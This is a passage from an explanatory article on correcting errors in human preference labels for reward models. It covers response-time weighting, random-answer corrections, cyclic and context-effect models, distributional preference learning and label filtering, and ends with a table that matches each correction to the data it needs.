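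Response times can also help when annotators disagree. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model which sees only a few of a new person's labels can't always adapt to that person's preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate the average strength of preference among anonymous annotators by giving faster answers more weight. Their method works even if each annotator gives only one label. With a threshold of 1, answers that took 0.25, 0.5 and 2 units of time get weights of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.004 respectively.

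Giving slower labels less weight could reduce the bias from forced choice, because people seem to be slow on pairs they would rather defer. In the earlier reversal example, 40 of 100 annotators would rather defer, and they favour the all-round response by 28 to 12. The other 60 favour the bold response by 33 to 27. The bold response wins if the would-be deferrers' labels get, on average, less than three eighths (6/16) of the weight of the others. In the film experiment, people took about 1.4 times as long on pairs they would have deferred. A slowdown of that size, from 0.5 units of time to 0.7, would cut a label's weight to 0.47, which is not quite enough.

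The weighting is risky because careless annotators are fast too. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response after a second would seem to have extremely strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main analysis that everyone has the same threshold. They tested the method on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between payments at different times, and they note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

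### Does reading time spoil the signal?

When annotators compare chatbot responses, variation in reading time could easily hide differences in deciding time. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes 150 seconds. The extra 0.7 seconds that people spent on hard pairs in the film experiment is less than half a percent of that. Deciding between long texts probably takes longer than deciding between posters, but reading time could still vary by far more than deciding time.

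Reading time also creates a bias. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and take 10 seconds to decide after reading. If reading takes 50 seconds, the ratio of average choice to average time is 0.5/60, but if it takes 150 seconds, the ratio is 0.5/160. The preference would seem less than half as strong in the second case, simply because the responses were longer.

Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time people spent taking in the options made little difference, but they assumed this time was the same for every pair. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text. Subtracting an estimate of reading time wouldn't fully solve the problem, because annotators can start to form a preference while they read.

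*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats faster answers as stronger preferences. To avoid comparing response times across different people or tasks, it groups comparisons by annotator, and optionally by features such as text complexity, then uses only the order of the times within each group. With simulated times, this method matched ordinary training using 61–83% of the data. The language-model experiment measured strength of preference by how far annotators agreed.

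A developer could also record how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected word-by-word estimates of where annotators were looking, along with their preference labels. Such data might distinguish reading from rereading and hesitation. Developers should record response times but not use them to weight labels until somebody shows that they predict how strongly annotators prefer one long response over another.

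### Correcting for random answers

Another way to handle forced labels is to assume that some of them are coin flips. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use such a model for AI systems that refuse to choose between two options or say they are picking at random. If a fraction α of answers are random:

P(A chosen) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(Δ)

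This is the earlier formula for forced shares, with d equal to α and q fixed at 0.5. If the developer knows α, the corrected preference is:

p = (P − α/2) / (1 − α)

The correction works if undecided annotators split evenly. When a fifth of them guess and the observed preference is 70%, it recovers the true 75%. But if undecided annotators lean towards one response, it makes the bias worse. Substituting the formula for forced shares into the correction gives:

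corrected share = p + d × (q − 0.5) / (1 − d)

A lean among would-be deferrers adds d × (q − 0.5) to the labels, and the correction enlarges this amount by dividing it by 1 − d. In the reversal example, the correction raises the all-round response's share from 55% to 58%, even though only 45% of the willing choosers prefer it.

Developers can estimate α from the labels if they assume it is the same for every pair. People would then disagree even about obvious pairs, so agreement that never rises above 95% suggests an α of 10%. A constant α may be a reasonable model of careless clicking, but not of indecision, since few people are undecided about obvious pairs.

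A developer who has used dual response to measure d and q can correct for a lean:

p = (P − d × q) / (1 − d)

In the example, this gives (0.55 − 0.28) / 0.6, or 45%. If every annotator answered the second question, the developer can drop the labels of those who would have declined. The formula is more useful for older forced labels, as long as d and q come from similar annotators and similar pairs.

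A developer can try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long responses, directly, but removing the whole effect of length assumes that nobody had a good reason to prefer the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight lean towards length in preference data. It also cites work in which two methods of reducing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured longer answers.

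### Models that allow cycles

The General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers, v, instead of a single score. It calculates the log-odds of preferring A to B as:

s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

The matrix W is arranged so that s(A, B) = −s(B, A). In the simplest version, we can picture each response as a point on a circle, with log-odds proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. Suppose the detailed, friendly and brief responses to the request for a pay rise are 120 degrees apart, and the constant of proportionality is 0.8. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so the log-odds are 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69, and each response beats the next by two to one, as it did among Maya, Luis and Petra.

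The circle has no room for a fourth response that beats all three, because it would have to be less than half a turn from each of them in the same direction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers allow this for some cycles but not for all. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves the problem by adding an ordinary score, r:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

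A high enough r lets the fourth response win every comparison, while the other term represents the cycle.

On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the best version of this model scored 71.0% when built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, compared with 70.1% for both the Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model. Huang and colleagues emphasise its better results on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger language model its lead on these is one question in 102. Removing one of the model's components changed the average score by up to a point, and sometimes raised it, so a gain of 0.9 points is weak evidence that the model is better. The test also measures how well a model finds good answers, not whether it represents cycles in human preferences.

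Models that allow cycles need at least three responses to each prompt, with every pair compared. They also need many labels, because noise alone could produce cycles in about 16% of one annotator's triples, and a flexible model could learn these false cycles as well as real ones. Establishing a two-to-one majority takes about 95 labels per pair, or 285 for a cycle of three, although a model that pools labels from similar prompts may need fewer for each pair.

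Psychological research gives more support to the idea that most people's priorities change than to the idea that their preferences are circular. Chawla and colleagues model changing priorities with several rankings, each free of cycles, and assume that every answer follows one of them. Using several rankings often predicted the choices of seven language models better than using one. Neither approach would correct a bias towards all-round or long responses, because such a bias produces no cycles.

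### Models with context effects

If other responses influence a choice, a response's score should depend on what else the annotator sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the score of option j in a set as a sum:

u(j) = own value + effect of each other option + effect of each pair of other options + …

The probability of choosing each option is proportional to e^u(j), where u(j) is the option's score. A single option's effect on the scores can represent the attraction effect, and a pair's effect can represent the compromise effect. In the earlier decoy example, D raised B's score by 0.32 relative to A's. Only this relative effect can be estimated, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

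The researchers tested DeepHalo on choices of hotels and transport. For shopping trips around San Francisco, its prediction error on new data was 1.53, compared with 1.73 for a model without context effects. Limiting it to the effects of single options and pairs barely changed its fit to these choices, so the more complicated effects seem to matter little. Nobody appears to have tested it on preference labels for AI responses.

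To estimate context effects, developers need to show the same or similar responses in different sets, for example in a ranking of four and again as an isolated pair. They shouldn't fit a model of context effects to isolated pairs alone, because if one response's effect on another can differ for every pair, the model can fit any set of labels, including cycles and random errors. The case for using such a model on chatbot responses is weak anyway, since the attraction effect is unreliable when options aren't described by numbers.

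### Learning a range of scores

A reward model can also learn a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator is. One version gives each response an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, τ:

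P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(τ(A)² + τ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The paper proves that when developers compare every pair of responses equally often, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by their average win rate. This ranking can differ from one based on how much people benefit on average. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The ordinary reward model therefore gives this information a low score, even though the grants matter a great deal to a minority of users. Preference labels alone can't always reveal the average benefit, and a distributional model doesn't remove this limit.

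It can still show where people disagree. The researchers used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one model on both kinds of label without marking which was which. The responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in that model's scores, compared with 89% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% for one trained only on harmlessness labels.

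The researchers also tested pairs in which one response complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. A distributional model did so in 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but in 13% when they used the low end of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

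These models could help distinguish two kinds of even split. Two nearly identical paragraphs should have similar, narrow ranges, while the candid response to the novelist might have a wide one, because some people value candour much more than others. The width has to be estimated from comparisons with other responses, since an even split within a single pair implies equal averages whatever the ranges are. For example, a response that scores one point higher on average than another with a standard deviation of 0.5 would win 92% of the time if its own standard deviation were also 0.5, but only 69% of the time if it were 2.

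Guessing also makes ranges wider, so a wide range doesn't show that annotators really disagree. If undecided annotators lean towards one response, its average score will be too high. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the approach further and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a more general probabilistic model of rewards. That model can still learn the wrong scores from biased labels.

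### Filtering

Developers can try to remove errors instead of modelling them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. They relabelled or discarded suspicious pairs rather than giving them a lower weight, and reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs.

People first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and AI tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, with the checked ones as examples, and the team trained a reward model on the results. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team kept a label if the reward model also scored the chosen response higher. Otherwise language models made the final decision. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked labels. One way for a label to enter the final dataset was to agree with this model and with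 either the language models or the main reward model.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model the team tested. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs had failed to improve on the starting model, so probably many of the original labels were wrong.

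But this doesn't show that filtering is safe for human labels. The small first stage used all the pairs that people had originally labelled, so the large automatic stage mostly corrected labels from machines. The same method can erase disagreement between people. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer A and 25 prefer B. The reward model scores A higher, so it flags the 25 labels for B. If the language models also favour A, every remaining label will be for A, whether the developer discards the 25 or reverses them. The reward model will then learn a near-certain preference instead of a score difference of 1.10.

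Filtering can also reinforce a bias. In the reversal example, a reward model trained on the forced labels scores the all-round response higher, so it would flag the 45 labels for the bold response, even though most willing choosers prefer the bold response.

Helping annotators judge may work better than filtering their labels afterwards. In a smaller experiment by the Skywork team, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points when people checked labels with only the conversation and the two responses. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what mattered for each task, and 3.2 points when they used the full procedure with search engines and AI tools.

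When developers filter labels, an annotator's contradicting herself on a repeated pair is a better reason to drop a label than her disagreeing with the majority. Filtering on self-contradiction still removes some weak preferences. A test that uses only "much better" labels, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can't show how a reward model handles close pairs.

### Matching the correction to the error

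| Error | Correction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no place for responses that annotators find equal | Rao–Kupper or Davidson model | "Equal" answers, recorded separately from indecision and rejection |
| The model can't represent annotators rejecting both responses | Fixed score for "both bad" | "Both bad" answers |
| Labels don't show how strong preferences are | Response-time model | Times for attentive annotators, with reading time separated out |
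| Undecided annotators guess evenly | Random-answer term | The share of annotators who guess |
| Undecided annotators lean towards one kind of response | Forced-share formula with measured d and q | Dual-response answers for each kind of pair |
| Single scores can't represent circular preferences | General Preference Model or Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | Three or more responses per prompt, with many labels for every pair |
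| Other responses influence the choice | DeepHalo | The same or similar responses shown in different sets |
| Annotators apply different standards | Distributional preference learning | Each response, or similar ones, compared with several others |
| Labels are mistaken | Filtering or relabelling | Carefully checked labels, and repeats to help separate mistakes from disagreement |
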